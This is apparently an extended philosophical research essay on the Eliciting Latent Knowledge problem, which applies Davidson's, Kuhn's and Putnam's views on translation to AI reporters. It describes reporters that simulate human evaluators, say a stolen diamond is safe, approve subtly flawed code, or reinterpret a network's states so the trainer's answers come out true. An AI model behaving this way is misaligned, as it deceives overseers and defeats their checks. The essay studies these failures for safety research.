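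We can translate what the nine-year-olds say, but they can't translate everything we say. Davidson remarks in a parenthesis that he will neglect possible asymmetries like this one. Turska (2025), in *Not agreement but understanding*, argues that Davidson's theory gives an implausible account of them. Children and adults, or experts and laypeople, may interpret one another with different concepts, and giving either side more facts does not remove the difference. We should expect an asymmetry with a capable predictor too. It may model human talk well enough to forecast what we would say about any video, while we can't interpret its internal state at all. Such one-way failures are the case that matters most for ELK, and Davidson does not address them.

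### Kuhn on learning a language one cannot translate

Kuhn replied in 1983 to Davidson and to Hilary Putnam, another philosopher who had attacked incommensurability. Putnam had written that if the ideas of seventeenth-century scientists were untranslatable, we could think of those scientists only as animals that respond to stimuli with noises. In the passages that Sankey quotes, Kuhn answers that an interpreter faced with an unintelligible text starts by learning its language, not by translating it. Whether that language can then be translated into the interpreter's own remains an open question.

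Sankey adds three points in Kuhn's favor. Bilingual people don't translate in their heads during a conversation. Children learn a first language when they have nothing to translate it into. If people had to translate a language before they could understand it, nobody could have made the first translation.

An example from chemistry shows what Kuhn meant. Some eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, and they spoke of "dephlogisticated air." Sankey holds that this phrase has no translation in the later oxygen theory, although some uses of it did refer to oxygen. A historian can still learn to use it as those chemists did.

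Kuhn's distinction seriously weakens the step about organizing. Davidson wants to show that we could not discover that a language sorts things differently from ours unless we could translate most of it. We may well have to understand the language to discover this, but Davidson gives no argument here for moving from understanding to translation. Sankey says that this "begs just the question at issue." The charge is fair, because nobody who agreed with Kuhn would grant that understanding a language requires being able to translate it.

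Sankey's objection to the step about truth achieves less. Suppose a field linguist has mastered a language, called Alien, that does not translate into English. The linguist notices that Alien speakers attach a certain predicate to the names of sentences, and that the result is assertible exactly when the original sentence is. English speakers use "is true" this way, so the linguist has good reason to count the predicate as the Alien word for "true." Yet the linguist can't state any Alien sentence's truth conditions in English. If the story is coherent, we have some grasp of truth apart from translation.

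But the story assumes that the linguist has mastered an untranslatable language, and a follower of Davidson will ask how we know that. Each side starts from what the other denies, so Sankey shows that Davidson's premise about truth is disputed, not that it is circular. Davidson also faces a difficulty that doesn't depend on the linguist, because he grants that a few sentences of a mostly translatable language may resist translation. Presumably each of those sentences is true or has a true negation, but if we understand truth only through Convention T, our concept of truth doesn't apply to them.

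The natural reply is that English can borrow the words it lacks. Once the linguist understands an Alien sentence, English can adopt its vocabulary, as it has adopted many foreign words, and then anyone can write down when the sentence is true. Sankey objects that changing a language is not translating into it, and that the sentence already has truth conditions before English adopts its vocabulary. A follower of Davidson could accept both points and say that "our language" always meant any language we could come to speak. This removes the circularity but changes the conclusion. The argument would then show at most that nobody could have evidence of a scheme that no human could learn.

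Kuhn and Davidson may not be very far apart. By 1983, Kuhn claimed only local incommensurability, in which most terms keep their meanings from one theory to the next and translation fails for a small group of terms that define one another. Davidson had already said that we can make sense of local breakdowns in translation. People who reject relativism can also doubt that every language must translate into every other. *Schemes and Rudiments* aims to improve Davidson's attack on scheme-content dualism, and argues that this principle is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

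For ELK, Kuhn's reply suggests that people might learn a predictor's concepts without a translation. Experiments would have to show whether they can. Kuhn's historian is better off than people who replace their own Bayes net with the predictor's, because the historian keeps both vocabularies. But the diamond's owners want to know in English whether it is there. To answer them from the predictor's state, someone has to relate the two vocabularies, at least for that sentence.

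### Different schemes within one language

Davidson's first step links having a different conceptual scheme to speaking a language that cannot be translated. In *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), Nevo draws on Davidson's own work for counterexamples to the claim that there are no alternative schemes because there are no untranslatable languages. Nevo argues that Davidson's case for this claim rests on an equivocation. In *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009), Wang cites Nevo for the view that a single language may contain more than one scheme.

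Sankey illustrates this possibility with an old theory of motion, which held that projectiles have something called impetus. In English, we can define "impetus" as that theory did and then show that nobody could construct the definition from Newtonian principles. The two theories' vocabularies do not translate into each other, but both belong to English, so an English speaker can compare them without paradox.

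Wang thinks Davidson refuted one notion of a conceptual scheme and mistook it for the only one. The notion came from Quine, and on Wang's reading it treats a scheme as a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Quine confirmed part of this in his reply to Davidson, saying that he could have written "language" wherever he had written "conceptual scheme," and that by a very alien scheme he meant a language "awkward or baffling to translate." *Conceptual Scheme Differentiation* (1991), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Calgary, also finds Davidson's definition too narrow. It argues that some expressions remain untranslatable even when an interpreter follows Davidson's rules as closely as possible.

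A defender of Davidson can reply that Davidson was entitled to choose which view to attack. Whorf and Kuhn had both said that translation fails, and that made their claims exciting. If two schemes can both be expressed in English, they are like the modest examples that Davidson says we have no trouble understanding, and he need not deny that they exist. On this view, his critics have defended the phrase "conceptual scheme" without defending conceptual relativism.

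This seems right as a defense of Davidson, and it means his definition is narrow but not circular. But the narrowness matters a great deal when someone applies his conclusion to AI. We can describe both of the SmartVault's Bayes nets, the human's and the predictor's, in English, and a reporter still needs a map between them, so an ontology mismatch doesn't require an untranslatable language. Anyone who argued from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no ontology mismatches" would be equivocating on "scheme," whether or not Davidson did.

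### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

These objections all concern human or imagined languages. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether Davidson's method would work on AI systems. They argue that an AI could have contents that we lack, where content is what a state or an utterance represents.

Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches data such as medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a parasite we already know. It might also fall outside categories such as "disease" and "violence", and we would struggle to say even what sort of thing it was. We would still know that the system was classifying things. In a more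 extreme example, an AI draws maps and keeps revising its own methods until the maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations in ways that nobody can read. Even a program that prints the English sentence "Lucie is high risk" may be using our words to express contents of its own.

A follower of Quine and Davidson would object that we could always use radical interpretation to translate such a system. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons for doubt. The first is that the method may produce no translation. We might recognize an alien activity as intelligent and see that beliefs and desires guide it, but find that none of our categories draws the same distinctions. The second, which they consider more important, is that the system may lack the states or behavior the method requires. Radical interpretation depends on identifying beliefs and desires, or rational action, or knowledge, but AI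 systems may have no desires, and states that resemble beliefs only by analogy.

Cappelen and Dever's first reply is weaker than it looks. The unknown factor in the lifespan example applies to patients, birds and weather, all of which we can identify, so it is one of the local failures that Davidson allows. If the failure went further, he would ask how we could tell which beliefs guide the aliens when we can't translate anything they say. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that we could, which is no more of an argument than Davidson's assumption that we couldn't.

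The second reply is more fundamental, but it might support Davidson's view. If a system has no beliefs, desires or rational actions, he could say that it has no contents either, alien or otherwise. Cappelen and Dever therefore need some other reason to attribute content to it, and they recognize the problem. They imagine someone called Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When told that the rock has no intentions and takes part in no conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever agree that this reply is inadequate. Anyone who says that a system gets its contents in an alien way has to explain why they count as contents at all.

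Cappelen and Dever suggest starting from what content does for us, such as explaining actions and letting us assess them as rational, and then looking for something in the machine that does a similar job. They imagine an AI that helps guide the global economy. The contents of its outputs might be probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. We could count these as contents if attributing them to the AI made the best sense of how well it guides the economy. This AI is very different from the quartz crystals, and a predictor that runs a vault would also pass such a test more easily than a rock would. But in applying the test, we judge a system's states by the part they play in its success, which is similar to what a radical interpreter does. So they have shown that the method might need to be more general, but not that it could fail completely while content remained.

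### Bridging and integration

If an AI had contents that we lack, strict translation would be impossible, because we would have nothing to translate them into. Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to cope. One is bridging, or pairing the alien content with content of ours that is close enough to be useful. Sometimes the two are similar, and sometimes one is part of the other, as when a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. In harder cases we have to work out a new kind of correspondence. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean the same thing, but a listener who treated every "ouch" as a report would manage quite well.

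Christiano's map c looks more like a bridge than a full translation, since it drops whatever has no human counterpart. But the indirect map c* is also a bridge, and it works well for the owners in every case they can check. So asking for a bridge isn't enough, and Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that what counts as success can vary greatly between bridges.

Their point about safety could help separate the two maps. They suggest that if an AI had no concept of injury, we could check whether facts about human flourishing determine the content of one of its own concepts. We could likewise ask what determines whether a reporter outputs "diamond." For c, it is the diamond's location in the AI's model, and for c*, it is what the camera shows. This is the right question, but we would still need a way to find the answer inside a trained network.

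Their other remedy is integration, in which we acquire the alien content ourselves. Suppose an AI flashes a red light whenever it detects a feature we have no word for. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes." This is semantic deference, because the word's meaning includes a reference to the AI. It is easy but gains us very little, just as making up a word that means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek would not help us understand Greek.

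Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do. In metasemantic deference, we also rely on the AI, but the reliance helps determine the word's meaning without being part of it. If the AI is in fact picking out a property P, then "gloobish" means P when we use it. This would bring the alien content into our language, but Cappelen and Dever are unsure that it is possible. Deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more than you do, and perhaps AI systems don't know things. Even if deference can pass a meaning from one person to another, it may not be able to pass one from a machine to a person.

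Integration makes Davidson's claim that true sentences must be translatable easier to defend but less reassuring, if borrowing words counts as translation. Cappelen and Dever do not draw this consequence. Once "gloobish" means P, we can write that the AI's output is true of a thing if and only if the thing is gloobish. This satisfies Convention T, so the output is no longer untranslatable. But the vault's owners are hardly better off. If a reporter tells them the pedestal is gloobish, they can't use that information until they know whether gloobish pedestals have diamonds on them.

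### Whether the worry about mismatch begs the question too

A follower of Davidson, charged with assuming that content requires translation, could reply that the breaker makes the opposite assumption, which needs proof just as much. The breaker says that the predictor knows about the theft and that nobody can translate the state in which it knows this. Calling that state "knowledge" assumes that it has content, but the dispute is about whether a state can have content without being open to interpretation.

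The charge has some force against the way people usually describe ELK. "Latent knowledge," "honest" and "direct translator" all suggest that something in the predictor already has a meaning that only needs to be expressed. Cappelen and Dever doubt that AI systems are the kind of thing that can know. They suggest that such systems may be better seen as tools for extending our knowledge, and that we might look for knowledge in the people who use the outputs rather than in the machine. They also suggest that human knowledge may be one form of a more general state of tracking evidence, and that AI systems may have a different form of it.

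Either suggestion lets the breaker restate the worry without the disputed word. The predictor's internal state differs depending on whether the diamond is in the vault or a hacked camera is showing a false picture of it. The owners want to use that difference to find out which is true, but their training method may give them a reporter that ignores it. This version of the worry doesn't assume that the predictor knows, believes or means anything, just as we can tell a tree's age from its rings without assuming that the tree has beliefs.

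The restated worry doesn't beg the question against Davidson, because he was arguing about languages and the beliefs of their speakers. It does still assume that the predictor's state differs in the two cases, which the breaker can't take for granted. If nothing the predictor had to forecast depended on whether REAL′ or FAKE′ was true, training would not have taught it to distinguish them, and there would be no latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano and colleagues expect a good predictor to represent the tampering, which is plausible, but people can find out whether a particular network does so only by examining it.

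## The view that a translation exists and the problem is to find it

Christiano and colleagues expect each node in the human's Bayes net to correspond to some function of the predictor's nodes, and they look for a training method that finds these functions. They fear that training will instead produce a reporter that scores just as well without using the correspondence. They never claimed that a predictor's knowledge was untranslatable, so a proof that every concept can be translated into ours would not contradict them.

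They offer little support for the assumption that the correspondence exists. In a footnote they admit that they cannot specify what the functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist." They rely on the intuition that both nets predict well, presumably because each corresponds to reality in some way, so there should be a route from one to the other through reality. Davidson would object to a route through a world that nobody has described, but his argument, if it applies to predictors, would give them a better reason to believe the correspondence exists.

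ELK researchers can work without his help for now. The breaker needs only one situation where the right answer is obvious and the training method gives a wrong one, so the breaker can choose situations where the correct map is easy to state.

Christiano and colleagues also separate the existence of a correspondence from our ability to recognize it. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it are tables and people might take only a few, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we found it. This is only a possibility, though, and they want a procedure by which people could recognize a correct correspondence for any net, which an argument that a translation must exist does not supply.

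### How a correct translator can lose

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so something other than their answers has to decide between them. One option is to penalize complexity and train the reporter to minimize this sum:

answering loss + λ × complexity

The answering loss measures how bad the trainers judge the reporter's answers to be, and λ sets how much complexity matters. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same answering loss, so training favors the simpler one.

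At first this seems to favor honesty. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how its concepts depend on one another, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept shows up in the predictor. We could widen the gap by training a reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need the entire human model.

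However, the translator can grow with the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this growth. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, which stays fixed. They imagine using a predictor that models low-level physics to find out how many people are in a room. The rule for picking out people may be fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but it gets longer for molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Eventually the translator is more complex than the simulator, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter. They concede that the example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

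They work out a cleaner version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and from changes in these counts they infer objects, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. To answer a question about such an object, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history that contains the object's exact pattern of cells at the right place and time.

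The translator therefore has to store the whole pattern for each type of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly as the objects get bigger. With large enough objects, the translator could be more complex than the simulator.

This example shows why being translatable in principle doesn't help. The predictor's ontology is not alien here, because the translation is exact and fits in a few lines of code plus a list of patterns, but the penalty can still reject that translation for being too long. Davidson's argument, if it succeeds, guarantees that some translation exists but doesn't limit its length, and the penalty compares lengths.

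A penalty on computation time looks somewhat better. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run the human's reasoning about the whole video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, looking things up could also take a lot of computation. But the translator can reuse the predictor's work, and this advantage might grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more promising, though its success depends on whether the training questions include inferences that are hard enough for the simulator.

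Another idea is to reward the reporter for answering early in the predictor's computation. An honest reporter can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has computed that the robber takes it, while a simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed what the camera will show. This reward can fail if a skilled robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, its results already imply that nobody will believe the diamond was stolen, even though they don't yet determine whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that gives the first available answer can report at that point that the diamond is safe.

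In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals, which its *ELK prize results* sorts by the counterexamples that defeat them. One proposal was to require that small changes in the predictor's state produce only small changes in the reporter's answers. If ten robbers each put a screen in front of the camera, each twice as fast as the last, and only the tenth gets it up between two frames, then the ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event. A direct translator describes them in almost the same way, whereas a human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. Penalizing such jumps would count against the human simulator, but it could also count against the honest reporter. The predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence would change its state slightly but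 greatly change what that state represents, so the honest reporter's answer would jump.

Others proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary a great deal without tracking the diamond. As the Alignment Research Center points out, if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is too.

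Several of the counterexamples depend on that condition, and nobody has shown that it holds for real networks. They are enough to rule out a guarantee from the builder, which is all the breaker needs, but they don't establish how often training would go wrong.

### Border cases in narrow elicitation

Under narrow elicitation, the breaker can count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. The AI may leave out events that people have no concepts for, or attribute them to chance.

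The owners mainly need to know why things look fine. If a video shows healthy people going about their lives, the expected explanation is that the AI kept them safe and a working camera recorded them. But the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the people may be actors or machines built to look like people. In each case somebody has to work hard to make the result look normal. Narrow elicitation should reveal that the expected explanation is false, but it doesn't have to reveal what happened instead.

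Christiano and colleagues illustrate the approach with cases where the right answer is hard to pin down. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" It ought to say yes, even though it has no category for objects that last over time. People explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. If a thief had replaced the chair with a perfect copy at 7:05, it would clearly be wrong to say that the chair had just been standing there. If the thief had replaced it one tiny piece at a time, we might not know whether to call it the same chair, but it would still be false to say that nothing had happened to it.

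Davidson's account allows for this case. The AI lacks a simple equivalent of "the same chair," but we can tell this only because we and the AI agree on so much else, such as the time, the room and how the chair looks.

In another case, people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill with flu after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because outbreaks like this have a real cause and people have been using "miasma" to keep track of it. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, people might still blame miasma, but the AI should disagree with them.

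We could translate "miasma" as "bad air" and say that people are wrong about the party, or as "whatever spreads this illness" and say that they are right. As with the islanders' word for herring, cod and whales, nothing forces us to choose one translation over the other. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues would not base a counterexample on miasma, because they think the human theory is too thin to support unambiguous statements and that deciding what the AI should say is a problem for philosophy. But some questions have the same answer under either translation. The poisoner's guests suffered from neither bad air nor an infection, so "miasma" is the wrong answer under both.

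Their strawberry example concerns the limits of our word "strawberry". Suppose we ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. We have never had to decide exactly which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so we can't expect the AI to know whether the result is one. But we can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A manufactured one has no such history. If the AI made it by a process completely alien to us, it may be able to tell us only that something beyond our understanding happened. Here too, only one predicate is unclear, and we and the AI still agree about plates, plants and seeds.

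None of these cases requires an untranslatable scheme, so Davidson could accept all of them. Each time, Christiano and colleagues replace a question about what something is with a question about why it looks the way it does. This avoids much philosophy, but it doesn't make honest answers easier to get. If the copy of the chair is good enough, a human simulator will report that the chair has been there all along, because a person would conclude that.

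The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to base a method on such explanations. In a trained model, a diamond that is present at one moment will usually be present at the next, and *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking inside the model for an explanation of this pattern. ARC didn't expect to prove that the pattern holds and hoped for a weaker kind of explanation, but said at the time that it had no adequate notion of what that would be.

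### Tiny machines and the consequences we understand

Narrow elicitation is enough only if we don't need to hear about events we have no concepts for. Christiano used the example of the tiny machines to argue that we don't, because such events matter only through consequences we do understand.

The argument is that people need the AI to keep their options open while they stay safe and think carefully about what they value. They don't have to judge the whole future now, because if this goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then whether they were really in control. So the machines do lasting harm only if they interfere with people's safety or their thinking, and people can describe both in their own terms. Christiano adds that an AI that causes or can prevent such interference must have some grasp of where the machines are leading, even if its detailed forecasts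 cover only a few weeks, and that it could report that much.

Christiano and colleagues describe a case that partly challenges this argument. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, "chance" is still an acceptable explanation under narrow elicitation, because people don't expect any other explanation for a random pick. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris." The explanation that he learned the answer in school would then be plainly wrong. So narrow elicitation detects a machine that takes over a process people have some model of, but misses one that only influences what already looked random.

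A patient manipulator could work entirely through nudges, as the machines that bias people toward making paperclips do. An AI could attribute each biased event to chance and meet the standard every time. Someone would have to ask about the whole series of events to discover the bias.

Understanding the consequence is also not enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips and carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and starts making as many as possible. Everyone understands this outcome, but the viewer now approves of it, and nothing in the intervening five years looks like manipulation. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation cannot distinguish noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand."

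To remedy this, they suggest comparing possible futures. Before seeing the advertisement, the viewer would have been just as happy to watch any of many others. In nearly all the futures where the viewer watches a different one, the viewer thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad. This is a reason to distrust the one future in which the viewer likes the idea, even if nobody can say how the advertisement worked.

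The remedy has problems. Suppose people can live in many atmospheres but slowly go mad in all except the usual one. If we trusted the majority of possible futures, we would take madness to be the correct result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those in which people have lived so far. The AI would also have to work out what would have happened if other agents, including hostile ones, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible but far from certain that the AI could do this, and say that it may go beyond what a solution to ELK would provide.

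So Christiano's argument needs amending. It covers only consequences that people would object to beforehand, and only if the AI can compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. It also doesn't cover harm that the AI doesn't foresee, though ELK could not have helped in that case because the AI has no knowledge to report.

The argument also doesn't depend on Davidson. It requires only honest reports about consequences, so it would work equally well if people could never understand the tiny machines. A human simulator would not give us such reports, because it would describe people as choosing freely whenever they appear to be.

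### The impossibility theorems

A recent result lets us check whether the trouble with reporters comes from mismatched concepts at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of causes and effects with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives in training. In one of the paper's examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't mention sunshine, so the developers can't check the AI's answers about sunshine directly.

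One diagram describes the actual environment and another describes the agent's beliefs about it. A truthful answer gives a variable's actual value, while an honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's diagram, given what the agent observes. If a soccer referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful.

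These definitions require both diagrams to contain the same variables, so Friedl and colleagues assume that they do. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in your model of the world. Their definition gives no result in that case, because an agent without a sunshine variable has no most probable value for it.

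We could extend the definition if there is a correct map c from the agent's histories to ours. The agent's belief that it was sunny would be the total probability of the histories that c maps to sunny ones. The direct translator in the Game of Life works this way. If no such map covers sunshine, Davidson could say that the agent has no belief about sunshine, and so has nothing to be honest or dishonest about. That seems right, and the developers would be in the same position as if they had asked someone who didn't know.

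The theorems concern agents that share our variables. An evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. This is a human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is dishonest. This is because at some point the agent's best guess about the weather differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict, and only the guess about the verdict earns the reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't learn to anticipate them. The proof also assumes some technical conditions, for example that the agent's answer affects the world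 only through the reward.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same behavior is optimal for both. So an agent that has learned to seek agreement gets a perfect score in training and goes wrong only when the evaluator does. For instance, an AI might learn to judge code from an engineer's correct labels, and later approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

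Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent with a perfect score, and an evaluation simulator has a perfect score, so of course the strategy may produce one. Friedl and colleagues also define indifference partly by what the developers know, so the theorem means that developers have no guarantee of honesty. It doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to strategies that are not indifferent, such as one that examines the agent's internals or prefers simpler agents. But a preference for simplicity may favor the human simulator, as the Game of Life example shows, so developers need a preference that favors honest agents.

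In one attempt to get more out of training, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model with oversight of varying quality and tells it which quality to expect. In deployment, the model is asked for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. This should make it harder for the model to succeed by imitating one particular evaluator. But if all the evaluators in training share a blind spot, the model could extrapolate to an excellent evaluator with the same blind spot, and nothing in the training data would count against this.

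For the dispute over Davidson, the most useful part of the theorems is an assumption that Friedl and colleagues list as a limitation. They assume that the agent and its developers share every variable and use the same unique name for each. Nothing is left to translate, yet training can still produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would think. The SmartVault's owners would be in this situation if Davidson had proved that every predictor must share our concepts. They could be sure that the predictor had the concept of a diamond, but not that the reporter's answer depended on where the diamond was.

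## Whether the principle of charity picks the honest reporter

The principle of charity can favor the wrong reporter. An interpreter who follows it assumes that the predictor is mostly right and keeps whichever of two translations produces more agreement. But the vault's owners are sometimes wrong about the diamond, and a translation that matches their beliefs is then wrong too.

### Four cases in the vault

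A small example shows how this happens, though it is a reconstruction and does not come from Davidson or from Christiano and colleagues. Suppose the diamond is either in the vault or stolen, and the camera either works or has been hacked to show a diamond whatever happens. The owner sees only the video and doesn't suspect a hack. The predictor's net has a variable D, which is on when the diamond is in the vault, and a variable V, which is on when the video shows a diamond. The owner has to decide whether to translate D or V as "the diamond is there."

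| Diamond | Camera | Owner thinks the diamond is there | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Working | Yes | On | On |
| In the vault | Hacked | Yes | On | On |
| Stolen | Working | No | Off | Off |
| Stolen | Hacked | Yes | Off | On |

The predictor agrees with the owner in three cases out of four if D means "the diamond is there," and in all four if V does. The owner can judge the predictor only by the owner's own opinion of what is true, so an owner who wanted as much agreement as possible would choose V. A reporter that used this translation would behave like a human simulator, and after a theft hidden by a hack it would say the diamond is safe.

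Asking more questions can widen the dishonest translation's lead. In all four cases, the owner also believes that the camera is working. The predictor's own variable for a working camera matches this belief in only two cases, whereas a node that is always on matches it in all four. Over both sentences, the honest translation scores five out of eight and the dishonest one eight.

Training a reporter on the owner's labels has much the same effect. Christiano's trainers leave out the cases that fool people, but this only removes the last row of the table, and D and V match in the other three rows.

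### A logician's account of the problem

c.trout (2022), in *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a similar difficulty from a logician's point of view. In logic, an interpretation of a set of sentences starts with a collection of objects, called the domain. It specifies which object each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. The sentence "Rex barks" is true under an interpretation if the object it assigns to "Rex" is among those it assigns to "barks." This sort of truth is easy to get, because a different interpretation of "Rex" or "barks" can make a false sentence true.

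c.trout treats the predictor's net as the domain and the teacher's answers as the sentences. Gradient descent then searches for a dictionary, from English words to parts of the net, that makes the teacher's answers true. Even a guarantee that every reporter is an honest translator would not be enough. Such a reporter never tampers with the truth values that its dictionary yields, but training can still give it the wrong dictionary. Someone who translates between two human languages gets corrections from speakers of both. The predictor never objects that a translation isn't what it had in mind.

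The intended dictionary maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. There will probably also be many "scrambled" dictionaries, such as one that maps "diamond" to the representation of eggs. These rely on accidental correlations, or on two parts of the net that happen to have the same structure. If a scrambled dictionary makes more of the teacher's answers true than the intended one does, training will select it, and such dictionaries become more likely as the predictor grows relative to the number of answers. More training data would eliminate many of them, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. But a scrambled dictionary that makes the training answers true also makes their logical consequences true, so it would pass some new tests as well.

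c.trout worries more about reporters that would survive any amount of such data. One kind, a "second-hand simulator," finds the predictor's model of human reasoning and translates from that. Another kind, a "Gödelizer," works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the net that makes it true. The name refers to Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some," is true under some interpretation.

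The interpretation the theorem guarantees may need infinitely many objects, while a network has only finitely many parts. But if a finite, consistent list of answers contains only names and predicates, without "all" or "some," any domain with at least as many objects as the list has names can make it true. So when a robber has the diamond and the hacked camera shows it on its pedestal, a Gödelizer can apply "in the vault" to whatever is in the robber's pack, which makes the teacher's answer, "The diamond is in the vault," true.

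A Gödelizer could use a different dictionary for the next video. c.trout suggests that a penalty on computation time might lead it to reuse dictionaries, but doubts that this would limit it to one. Even a single dictionary that always translates V as "the diamond is there" matches the owner perfectly in the four-case example.

### Harmless and harmful reinterpretations

Scrambled dictionaries are an old problem in philosophy. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, which are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that no evidence about which sentences people accept could settle what their words refer to, and called this the inscrutability of reference.

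There is a general way to produce such alternatives. Let π be any one-to-one rearrangement of the objects in the domain. If a name referred to x, let it now refer to π(x). If a predicate applied to x, let it now apply to π(x). Then for any name a and predicate F:

F applies to a's new referent if and only if F used to apply to a's old one

The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its truth value although the words refer to different things.

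Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, accepts this indeterminacy and compares it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but both scales record the same facts. This seems right for rearrangements. If a reporter's dictionary differs from the direct translator's only by a rearrangement, the two reporters give the same answers in all four cases, including "no" when a hack hides a theft, so the owner loses nothing. V and D differ by more than a rearrangement, because they disagree in the fourth case and so don't record the same facts.

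Davidson adds that we can't switch translation manuals without notice, just as we can't compare one weight in pounds with another in kilos. That restriction would rule out a Gödelizer that changed its dictionary from one video to the next, but not a reporter that always used V.

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, from around 1980, is closer to the problem of the vault. Putnam considered an ideal theory, which is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone could make. If the world contains enough objects, the completeness theorem provides an interpretation under which the theory is true. A realist who says the theory could still be false must explain what rules out this interpretation. If the realist answers that words refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to them, Putnam replies that this is just more theory, because we can reinterpret "causal relation" too.

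The same reply works against a trainer who labels more sentences. The owner might tell the reporter, "I mean the diamond itself, not a picture of it." But training only has to find a dictionary that makes this sentence true as well, which can be easy, as it was when the always-on node stood in for a working camera. A remedy therefore has to limit which dictionaries training can select, rather than add another sentence for the dictionary to satisfy.

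c.trout proposes two remedies of this kind. The first makes the reporter pay attention to the network's structure. Experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, would say what particular pieces of the predictor do, and the reporter would learn to give the same answers, starting with small pieces. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, but it could no longer treat the predictor as material to reshape at will. In the four-case example, an expert might notice that the variables for the robber's movements feed into D and that V depends on what the camera does.

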